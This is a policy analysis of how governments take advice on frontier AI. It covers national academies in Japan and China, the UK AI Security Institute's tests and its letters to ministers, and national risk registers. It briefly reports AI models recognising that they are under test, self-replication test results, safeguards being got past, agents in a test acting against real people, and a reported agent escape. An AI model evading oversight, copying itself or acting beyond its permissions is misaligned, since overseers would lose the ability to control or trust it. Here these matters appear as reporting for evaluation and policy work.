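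Japan's national academy, the Science Council of Japan, was a state body from its founding in 1949 until October 2026. It answered to the prime minister but worked independently, and its members chose their successors, according to *Concerns Over Autonomy and Independence of Japan's National Academy* (2023), published by Future Earth, a research network that the Council helps to fund. Regret over scientists' part in the Second World War shaped the Council, and it repeatedly opposed military research.

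Japan's prime minister formally appointed the members of the Science Council of Japan and normally approved every nominee. In 2020 Yoshihide Suga rejected six without explanation, according to Times Higher Education's *Japan science council reforms threaten autonomy, say members*. The governing Liberal Democratic Party then argued for changing the Council. Naoki Odanaka, an economic historian and officer of the Council, summarizes the party's case in *Science for Society, Yes, but How?* (Odanaka, 2025). The party complained that the Council contributed too little to policy and did not share the government's "sense of urgency". It also argued that a state body could never be fully independent, and that a system in which members choose members lacked transparency.

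In June 2025, parliament passed a law that makes the Science Council of Japan a special public corporation from October 2026. The government's strongest argument for the change is that members will elect new members in a general meeting and the prime minister will no longer appoint them, as the Government of Japan's *Summary of the Science Council of Japan Bill* shows. A prime minister will therefore be unable to block nominees as Suga did. Separate legal status also makes the Council more like academies in other rich countries.

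Critics reply that the law gives the government other ways to apply pressure. The prime minister appoints the Council's auditors, who check its operations as well as its accounts. A committee in the Cabinet Office comments on its performance, and the Council must plan its work six years ahead. The old law required the treasury to pay the Council's expenses, but under the new one the government "may" provide the subsidies it considers necessary.

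Odanaka tested the law against five requirements that the Council had set for any national academy. He found that it met two, since the Council still represents Japan's scientists and keeps an official status that supports this role. He thought it unclear whether the law provided stable funding or protected the choice of members, and concluded that it failed to make the Council's activities independent of the government. As an officer of the Council, he has a stake in the matter, and the government describes the Cabinet Office committee more mildly, as giving opinions on the Council's self-assessment. His point about the auditors is stronger, because even the working groups that helped prepare the reform had wanted to limit the auditors to financial matters.

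The Council's president at the time, Mamoru Mitsuishi, expressed "deep regret" that parliament had made none of the changes the Council wanted (Science Council of Japan, 2025). But committees in both houses passed resolutions asking the government to respect the Council's independence, fund it adequately and explain the refusals of 2020. According to *Shimbun Akahata* (2026), the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, the new corporation held its first general meeting on 1 October 2026, and its members elected Kazuto Kato president. He promised to protect its independence, the newspaper reported.

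The Council may find it harder to give unwelcome advice on AI, particularly on military uses, if officials decide its subsidy each year. Ministers can also turn to Yutaka Matsuo's expert committee, which already advises the cabinet on AI strategy, and to a think tank on advanced technology that Japan established in November 2026 (*Japan Establishes Think Tank on Advanced Tech*, 2026). In 2020, the governing party wanted the Council to do more of that kind of work.

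### China's academies

China's main academies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, are state bodies that report to the State Council, the country's cabinet. The State Council appoints the president of the Academy of Sciences, which runs more than a hundred research institutes, while the Academy of Engineering concentrates on advice. Members elect new members, as in other countries. Much of the academies' advice goes to officials as internal reports, and a leader who agrees with a report may write instructions on it for ministries to follow.

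The arrangement can be very effective. By 2016 a team at the Chinese Academy of Engineering under the computer scientist Pan Yunhe had set out a programme for what it called "AI 2.0", with five areas of research, including autonomous systems and the combination of human and machine intelligence. The State Council's national AI plan of July 2017 adopted the same five areas. Few national strategies elsewhere match an academy's advice so closely.

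Academy members also speak to the top leadership directly. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a member of the Academy of Engineering, lectured the Politburo on AI. Xi Jinping spoke there of "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Zheng's lecture may have influenced Xi's remarks, but officials prepare such speeches in advance, and China had already signed the Bletchley declaration on AI safety in 2023.

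Defenders of the Chinese system can argue that scientists who are part of the state understand what its leaders need and can warn them in private without embarrassing them. The American biosecurity study was public and independent of its sponsor, but the administration that received it had not commissioned it.

The Chinese academies' dependence on the state probably affects which subjects they raise as well as what they conclude. Outsiders cannot measure this, because they mostly learn of internal advice when leaders act on it. If academy members warned the leadership about loss of control and the leaders ignored them, there might be no public record of the warning.

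## Testing institutes and advisers inside ministries

Testing institutes gather their own evidence, while academies and chief science advisers mostly judge evidence gathered by others. British ministers now rely on the AI Security Institute (AISI) when they warn the country about frontier AI. They drew on its work for a letter to businesses in April 2026 and for the prime minister's appeal for international rules that November.

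### Why governments test models themselves

Testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon requires knowing which steps are hard, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which the UK government published when it founded the institute in 2023, concludes that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security. Developers also test their models, but they have a financial interest in selling them.

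A testing institute can also inform ministers earlier than an international assessment can. The AI Security Institute tests leading systems before release, so a minister can hear about a new ability before outside scientists have been able to study it. The International AI Safety Report can cover that ability only after someone has published evidence of it.

### How the British tests work

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the fullest account of the institute's methods. By then its staff had studied more than 30 systems over two years.

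The testers start from a harm, such as an attack on a company's network, and work out which skills an attacker would need. Then they write harmless tasks that require those skills. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. In biology, the testers ask the model open-ended questions or have it write a protocol, the instructions a scientist follows in a laboratory. In other tests, the model works as an agent, using tools in a simulated network.

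Software marks the simpler tasks. Other AI models mark the protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that something essential is missing. Scientists have carried out some protocols in a laboratory to check the marks. A model may fail a task once and solve it the next time, so the testers normally run each task ten times. Where they can, they compare the results with those of human experts. They also have specialists try to get past the developer's safeguards.

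| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% success, early 2024 | 50% success, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take an expert an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40% success, mid-2025 |
| Simplified tests of self-replication | 5% success, 2023 | 60% success, 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | Worse than experts with PhDs, 2022 | Up to 60% better than them, 2025 |

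A minister reading quickly could misread some of these figures. The biology experts scored only 38% on the institute's questions, so a model that does 60% better scores about 61% and still gets many wrong. The 60% success rate on self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers, shows that models can use many of the necessary skills when testers ask them to. The institute had not seen any model attempt it unprompted.

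One of the institute's experiments with people bears on the question that divided the American academies and the International AI Safety Report. People without scientific training tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean that about 54% of the model group did. This is strong evidence that AI helps with planning, but it does not settle the argument about physical obstacles, because the participants did not have to carry out their protocols.

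The institute also compared two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's. But they found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

The institute warns that its results are not a forecast and may underestimate what models can do at their best. It sensibly keeps the details of its most dangerous tests secret, but this means that other scientists cannot repeat them. It also draws mainly on its own results, whereas the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) assesses the whole literature. Advisers should therefore start with the institute to learn what one new model can do, and with the report to learn whether experts agree about a risk.

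Ministers presented the results more positively. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, welcomed "evidence, not speculation" and immediately turned to the benefits of AI for growth and public services.

### Six governments and their institutes

Governments use the name "institute" for bodies that do different work. The figures for Canada and Australia are founding budgets, and funding may have changed since.

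| | Where it sits | Began work | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Science department, then Cabinet Office from 2026 | 2023 | About $80 million a year | Tests frontier models, often before release |
| United States | Commerce Department | 2024 | $10 million a year | Tests models under voluntary agreements |
| Japan | A public agency for information technology | 2024 | No comparable figure | Writes guides to evaluating and attacking AI systems |
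| Canada | Industry department | 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Funds research, partly through outside bodies |
| India | IT ministry's AI programme | 2025 | No comparable figure | Spreads projects across universities |
| Australia | Industry department | 2026 | A$29.9 million | Monitors and tests AI, and shares information with regulators |

When the six governments set up their institutes, none gave its institute the legal power to demand access to a model. The European AI Office differs because the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

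The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has about an eighth of the British institute's budget, though it should be the strongest of the institutes because most of the leading developers are in the United States. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since.

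The centre has also moved closer to the president. In the spring, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials, one for science policy and one for cybersecurity, to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House. Critics fear that officials there might alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

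The British institute's move to the Cabinet Office in the same year raises similar hopes and worries.

International assessments matter more to the smaller institutes. An adviser in Ottawa or Delhi has few national test results to compare with the International AI Safety Report, so the Report may be the best evidence available. The institutes can also pool their work, which lets governments use results from tests they could not have run themselves. In July 2026 an international network of institutes met in Seoul to discuss good practice in evaluation. That month the AI Security Institute and the American centre published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability.

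### From the Mythos tests to a letter to businesses

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. On 13 April the AI Security Institute published its evaluation of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The institute reported "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges and "significant improvement" on simulations of attacks with many steps.

Only two days later, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, sent business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They explained that criminals used to need rare skills for the most serious attacks, and that new models were starting to supply those skills. They also told businesses that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed".

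The institute distinguished steady progress on short challenges from a larger jump on long attacks. The ministers merged these into one judgement, which is a fair simplification for a company director.

The other change, to the doubling time, matters more. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months before. Over a year, a four-month doubling time multiplies a quantity by eight, and an eight-month one by less than three. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the eight-month figure describes only the length of the computer security tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. The institute called it an upper bound, so the true doubling time may already have been shorter and the acceleration smaller than it looks. Kendall and Jarvis did not name the quantity, and a reader could easily think that everything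 AI does improves at this rate.

Kendall and Jarvis asked businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, get the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate, and follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre, including signing up for its free warning service. They acknowledged that these were the same measures they recommended against ordinary attacks. The tests therefore changed how urgently ministers spoke, and perhaps how many people listened, but hardly changed the advice. Keeping the same advice may well have been right, because most attackers exploit old software and weak passwords whether or not an AI helps them.

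The government was slower to do its own part. The ministers promised to publish a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly", but at the end of November it was still unpublished, with publication planned for 9 December. At the rate given in their letter, the capability it described would have grown about fourfold in those eight months.

The letter relies only on national tests and company announcements. Kendall and Jarvis did not cite the International AI Safety Report, though its second edition had covered AI-assisted cyberattacks only ten weeks earlier. Kendall's predecessor, Kyle, had cited Bengio's report in 2025, telling Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that it "warns us" to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The difference probably has more to do with the evidence the ministers had than with the ministers themselves. By April 2026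 Kendall could name a model, a test and a date, and a business leader is more likely to act on those than on a survey of the literature.

### From the institute's letter to the prime minister's appeal

The November warning unfolded over three days. On Saturday 28 November Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The institute's letter is dated Sunday. On Monday Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee of MPs, and Downing Street published a press release and the letter.

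Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its research director, wrote mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. They argued that companies already use AI to build their next models. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German commentary, lists much of their evidence:

- OpenAI's researchers each direct nearly six working days of AI agents' work per day of their own, against half a day at the start of the year.
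- Anthropic estimates that AI leads 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February.
- METR, using internal company data, estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as a result.
- About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Of some 100,000 records that its automated monitor flagged, people looked at about 50.
- In the institute's own evaluations, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was under test in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests.

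The last item updates the International AI Safety Report's finding that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. It let the institute tell the prime minister how far this trend had gone in one current model.

It is also the only item on the list that clearly comes from the institute's own testing. The others come from the companies or from METR's work with their data, because nobody outside a company can measure how its researchers use AI. Britain created the institute partly so that ministers would not have to rely on developers' claims, but ministers still have to rely on them for the subject that now worries the institute most.

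*Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes the letter's central judgement. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (ABC News, 2026) report what Burnham told the MPs. The table shows their quotations alongside the press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

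| | Institute's letter | Burnham's evidence | Press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it | Read the sentence aloud, including "highly uncertain" | Says AI may soon improve itself in ways nobody can "guarantee we could control"; no "highly uncertain" |
| Self-improvement | The prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" | Same words | "It looks like we could be approaching a moment" when development needs few or no people |
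| Pace | Progress "could now move extremely quickly" | The issue has grown in importance with "unbelievable" speed | Models are advancing "much faster than anyone expected" |
| Harm | "Potentially significant consequences" | "We're at the tipping point" where AI could do significant harm | "Huge risks"; the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" |

The word "could" remains almost everywhere. The prime minister quoted the clause "though remain highly uncertain" in full in his evidence, but the press release omits it, along with "potentially". In the row on pace, a cautious statement about the future became an unqualified claim about the past. That claim is false, because several forecasters had publicly predicted progress this fast.

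An Associated Press story carried by ABC News weakened the hedge further, reporting that the institute believes this "though is not certain". Hardly anybody is certain about the future of AI, so a reader learns much less from that phrase than from "highly uncertain".

Burnham did better than ministers often do by reading out the doubt along with the warning and having the letter published, so anyone could compare what he said with the original. But the letter's hedge is hard to use, because De Zoete and Burnikell attached no range of probability to "highly uncertain", and the sentence already contains "could". A minister cannot tell whether the institute would put the chance at 5% or at 50%, and those might justify different policies.

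The AI Security Institute published a separate explanation of the subject, its *Technical primer*, on the same day. Its staff wrote that there are reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up, and that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The press release includes neither point.

Downing Street also left out the institute's best argument for acting soon. De Zoete and Burnikell had concluded that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This is the International AI Safety Report's evidence dilemma, applied to a single risk. It explains why a government might act while its advisers are still highly uncertain. Without this argument, Downing Street had to make the danger sound more certain in its press release to justify the response.

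### What the November warning changed

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Its four proposed "guardrails" are that people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and that bad actors should not get hold of the technology. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

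A compact with the guardrail on control would require AI to do what people want, which nobody can yet guarantee. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the same letter, de Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Negotiators could still agree to limit what developers may build until such methods exist, but the press release does not propose this.

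The letter is also unlikely to have caused the decisions, since the government could hardly have designed a Cabinet committee and a G20 initiative between Sunday and Monday. The institute's staff had presumably briefed Downing Street for weeks, and the letter put in writing what officials already knew, in time for a hearing. It therefore served partly as justification, in Weiss's sense. The institute's earlier advice may still have shaped the plan, since the press release credits Burnham's conversations with the institute and with the heads of AI companies.

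Other events also contributed. In the week before the hearing, a cyberattack took some Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. In September, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, had called for a treaty after researchers at Anthropic issued public warnings. The new money came from the Budget, which had already set aside £500 million for frontier AI testing and cyber defence.

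The press release, the reports of Burnham's evidence and the press accounts of the letter do not mention an international assessment. This was a missed opportunity, because the UN Scientific Panel had reached much the same conclusion about control in July, with the backing of experts from many countries. A British institute's letter may persuade a British committee, but the governments of countries such as Brazil and Indonesia had no part in it and cannot check the secret tests. If Burnham wants the G20 to agree on the danger, he will probably need the international assessments more than he did at home.

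### Testing by consent

The British institute can test a closed model only if the developer lets it. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Burnham faced questions about it in the Commons and acknowledged that AI carries risks. Without Anthropic's account, it is impossible to tell whether the company refused outright, delayed access or disagreed about the terms. The report is surprising because Anthropic had let the institute test Mythos in April and had an agreement to cooperate with the British government.

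The institutes can always test open-weight models, which are some way behind the frontier, but they need permission to test the closed models that worry them most.

Even willing developers usually offer access late. According to ai-monitor, De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that companies use their most capable models internally for months before any government body or member of the public has access to them. If the main danger is that a model helps to build its successor, a test shortly before release comes after the model has done some of that work.

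A company that dislikes a published result can also refuse the institute access next time. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding for this reason, and its letter to Burnham was blunt. But the incentive exists, and outsiders would struggle to see its effect. Burnham responded by asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Access remains voluntary, though MPs have proposed giving the government legal powers to examine models.

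### Results that stay inside government

An institute that answers to a minister is not obliged to share its results with anyone else. The American centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems in 2026, and in August Congress began asking why. No public explanation has followed. The tests may continue and officials may read the results, but a state governor, a foreign adviser or anyone writing the next International AI Safety Report cannot.

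The British AI Security Institute publishes much more. In August it even disclosed, in its *Incident Report*, that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet a week earlier. But ministers still control some of what it publishes. The institute published the November letter because Burnham asked it to, and he could have kept it private.

The institute can brief a prime minister over a weekend, but MPs have found it harder to get a meeting. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI, business and work. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had waited almost two months for confirmation, and that the date he then proposed fell in a recess, when its members would be away. The delay may have been ordinary muddle at an overworked office, but it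 still shows that the prime minister's questions come before Parliament's.

Some details of testing should stay secret, such as how to get a model to help with a pathogen, but a government can still publish the results, as the British institute does.

### Advisers and the companies they test

Experts at testing institutes, like those on the academies' biosecurity committee, tend to have company ties. When the *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out, Jade Leung was both the British institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She had previously led a governance team at OpenAI. Such experience may make an official more inclined to trust former colleagues, make a company's staff more willing to take that official's calls, or both.

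Moves from government to AI companies have caused more trouble than moves the other way. Matt Clifford helped prepare the Bletchley summit and wrote the government's blueprint for AI and growth before he joined Anthropic. In a letter of 4 September, published on the UK Parliament website, the science committee's chair objected to his new job and asked whether companies must report incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents. If the government has replied, the reply has attracted little notice, and it remains unclear how ministers defend the arrangement.

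Rishi Sunak, who set up the testing institute as prime minister, has become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official committee that examined the appointment saw no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in the hope of getting the job, according to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. The Cabinet Office knew of no decisions he had made that concerned only Anthropic, but the committee still considered his closeness to the industry relevant.

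These checks are meant to detect past favours that a company might be repaying. They do less about an official who hopes to join a developer one day and has to decide how bluntly to report that its model failed a test. A government could require a waiting period before its testers and AI advisers take such jobs, but longer waits would make them harder to hire, and the institute competes with the same companies for staff.

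## Turning uncertain findings into national risk ratings

Emergency planners have to divide money and staff between floods, pandemics, power cuts and terrorist attacks. To compare these risks, officials in Britain and other countries rate the likelihood and impact of each in a national risk register. Findings about frontier AI are less likely to influence how planners divide money and staff until officials rate AI risks in the same way.

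Scientists rarely state their findings in a form that converts easily into a risk rating. Phrases such as "tests could not rule out" a danger, or "highly uncertain", which the AI Security Institute used in its letter to Burnham, include neither a probability nor a number of casualties. Officials have to supply both figures, and two careful officials may supply very different ones.

### The IPCC's scale

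Climate scientists had to communicate uncertain findings long before AI advisers did. The IPCC asks its authors to use calibrated language, in which each likelihood term stands for a stated range of probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out seven terms, from "virtually certain" (99–100%) to "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%). The sixth assessment used the same kind of scale, as the R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021) explains. The ranges overlap, so an outcome described as "likely" (66–100%) may be almost certain.

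Authors also rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Normally they give a probability only when their confidence is high. If scientists understand a process poorly, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to give neither a probability nor a confidence level, and instead to describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that nobody knows, since a 50% chance is a definite claim.

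### How readers understand the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability terms as the IPCC defines them. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of probability ranges at any time. The other two groups saw a range printed beside every term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

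The table gives the median estimates. "Words alone" combines the two groups that saw no numbers in the sentences, and "numbers beside the words" combines the other two.

| Term | Range the IPCC intended | Words alone | Numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |

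Without numbers, the typical volunteer read "very unlikely" as a one-in-three chance and did not distinguish it from "unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. Access to the IPCC's table helped only slightly. Printing the numbers helped more, reducing the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was still 17%, although the volunteers could see that it meant 10% or less.

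The researchers rewrote four of the sentences to get enough examples of the negative terms, and three ended up with clumsy double negatives, such as one calling it very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent. But the volunteers interpreted each term similarly across sentences, so the wording probably explains little of the result.

Budescu and three colleagues repeated the test in 2014 with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Nearly 11,000 people read eight sentences, either with the IPCC's table or with a range printed beside each term (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham Now, a news site of Budescu's university. Printing the ranges raised the share of readings that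 matched the IPCC's from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. It also brought readings in different languages closer together, which matters for an assessment that many governments read.

Printed numbers therefore help and are easy to add, but most readers still misinterpret the terms. Budescu wants the IPCC to move the boundaries as well, to where people naturally put them. When he and others applied the new boundaries to the British and Australian answers, about 40% of readings matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

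These participants were members of the public, and officials may read more carefully, but most ministers are also lay readers of science. The error matters especially for frontier AI, because scientists would probably call its worst outcomes unlikely or very unlikely. A minister who hears "very unlikely" and thinks of one in three will overestimate the danger several times over. The same words may also make the minister trust the finding less. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, a recent paper, argues that terms like "unlikely" may make readers doubt the evidence and the scientific consensus behind a statement.

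### What the International AI Safety Report leaves open

Bengio and colleagues express doubt mainly by describing the evidence and setting out alternatives, such as the scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. They attach no probability ranges to words like "likely". Planners can use the scenarios to check whether a policy would still work in each of them. The scenarios are less useful for comparing the risk from AI with the risk of flooding, because they describe how capable AI might become without giving the chance of a particular harm in a particular country.

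It is reasonable for Bengio and colleagues not to give probabilities, and the IPCC's rules would not allow them for most of these risks either. They could still use the IPCC's summary terms, such as "limited evidence, low agreement", which a hurried official is unlikely to misread as "no evidence".

The governments that asked for the report wanted institutions to be able to act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of the risks. To make that possible, a national adviser has to define a harm precisely enough that people could agree on whether it had happened. They then have to choose a time period, estimate the country's exposure, give a range of probabilities, and say how much to trust that range.

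Defining the harm is difficult. Budescu and colleagues found that readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. They suspected this was because the first event was vaguer, though the sentences also differed in other ways. If they are right, "loss of control" may have the same problem, since it is vaguer than either event.

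### How the British register works

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July as the public version of a classified assessment. The register covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Each risk has an owner, usually a ministry, which writes a reasonable worst case. This is the most severe plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the reasonable worst case for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill. The owner then estimates the chance that the worst case will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for deliberate attacks. The period for attacks is shorter because attackers change their methods faster. Experts from industry, universities, charities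 and local bodies challenge the results.

Officials convert the estimates into scores from 1 to 5. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including damage to essential services and the environment. The thresholds for deaths and cost below come from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
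| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

A British official cannot convert the IPCC's terms directly into scores on this scale, because "very unlikely" (0–10%) could mean any score from 1 to 4. For deliberate attacks, British officials use a different vocabulary, which they share with the intelligence agencies. It defines "unlikely" as 25–35%, so an "unlikely" attack gets the highest likelihood score.

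The impact scale stops at 5, which matters for frontier AI because a disaster that kills 2,000 people and one that kills a million get the same score. Each step up the scale multiplies the deaths by about five, so a million deaths would score 9 if the scale continued.

The government classes AI, like climate change, as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that wears down the economy, security or way of life. Officials assess chronic risks separately, so AI has no place of its own on the grid. However, the owners of acute (sudden) risks must show how chronic ones could make them worse. In the 2026 guide, the government's main example for AI is cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch.

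The government published its separate assessment, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. The Cabinet Office developed the method with McLean's Government Office for Science, so the chief scientific adviser's office did return to frontier AI after Bletchley. The AI entry concentrates on frontier systems. It describes biased outputs, disinformation, lost jobs and possible futures, and a diagram links AI to biological weapons, but officials gave AI no score for likelihood or impact. The entry's 14 notes include the paper on future risks that McLean's office had prepared for Bletchley, but not the International AI Safety Report, which had appeared six months earlier.

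In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked the Cabinet Office to include loss-of-control scenarios in the next register. According to Parallel Parliament, Dan Jarvis, the minister who answered, pointed to the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and said the science ministry kept its own AI risk register, which included such scenarios. The 2026 guide lists several new risks, such as failures of data infrastructure and interference in democracy, but not loss of control. A week after the new register came out, Burnham abolished the science ministry, so another department has presumably inherited its AI register.

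Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has assessed a much narrower risk. Its *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) concerns public bodies that build trained AI models into their own work. The centre will use it to revise its security guidance for those bodies.

The assessment's narrow scope makes it easier to act on, because a public body can refuse to connect a model to sensitive records. The British analysis covers much greater dangers, but nobody in the British government has comparable control over AI as a whole. Neither approach lets a planner compare the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack with that of a flood.

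### One finding, three ratings

Bengio and colleagues found that companies added safeguards because tests "could not rule out" their models helping novices make biological weapons. An official rating this finding could defend any of three interpretations.

A sceptical official would note that nobody has shown a novice making a weapon with AI's help, and would record no evidence of harm. Another might take the companies' caution as a sign that such help is possible, and rate the risk as unlikely but catastrophic. An official who buys medicines for emergencies might assume the help is real and plan for the finding as a worst case.

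The following numbers are all invented. They show how far the readings diverge and are not estimates of the real danger. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some group of novices will seriously try to make and release a pathogen in the next two years. Without useful help from AI, the group has a 0.1% chance of success, and with it, 10%. Let h be the probability that AI models really do provide that help. The chance of a successful attack is then

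0.2 × [(1 − h) × 0.001 + h × 0.1].

Suppose also that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people.

| Reading (invented numbers) | h | Chance of a successful attack | Likelihood score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of harm | 0% | 0.02% | 1 | 2 |
| Unlikely catastrophe | 20% | 0.42% | 2 | 42 |
| Worst case to plan for | 100% | 2% | 3 | 200 |

The impact score is 5 in every row, but the chance of an attack differs a hundredfold. The officials all read the same sentence correctly. Their estimates differ only because the sentence does not give a value for h, so they assumed different ones.

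The worst-case assumption makes sense for an official buying medicines, since having too much stock is better than having none, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether AI deserves more money than flooding. A minister could also mistake the worst case for a forecast and expect 10,000 deaths, a confusion that also arose during the 2009 swine flu outbreak.

The official could narrow the gap by asking the developers how their tests work. A test that fails to clear a model provides some evidence of danger, but how much depends on how often it clears harmless models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tests fail to clear 95% of models that give real help and 40% of those that do not. An official who started with h at 20% should then raise it to

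(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 37%.

The chance of an attack rises from 0.42% to 0.76%, but the score stays at 2. If the tests never cleared any model, the official would learn nothing from their failure to rule out danger and should stay at 20%.

The companies' finding concerns only h. British officials rate the risk of a deliberate attack by weighing the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and AI mainly changes capability. The intelligence agencies would have to estimate how many groups want to try, and health officials how many people would die. Someone must also decide whether h describes the models with or without their safeguards, though this may matter less than it seems, since the AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

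Officials could record the result by raising the register's existing rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. But a likelihood score of 3 covers everything from 1% to 5%, so if AI quadrupled the chance of an attack from 1.2% to 4.8%, the score would not change. A planner who looked only at the scores would conclude that AI had made no difference.

### Whether to put numbers on AI risk

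The British government says it leaves AI unscored because chronic risks are "systemic and enduring", which makes the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective. The invented example supports another objection to scoring. Nobody knows h, yet the table's figure of 0.42% looks like a measurement. Officials may find it hard to abandon such a figure once they have written it down. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts anchor on earlier estimates, and that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

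Asking more experts does not remove the difficulty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a method in which experts usually give estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts estimated that, if current practices continue, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. On the British likelihood scale, each of the 18 would score at least as high as a pandemic.

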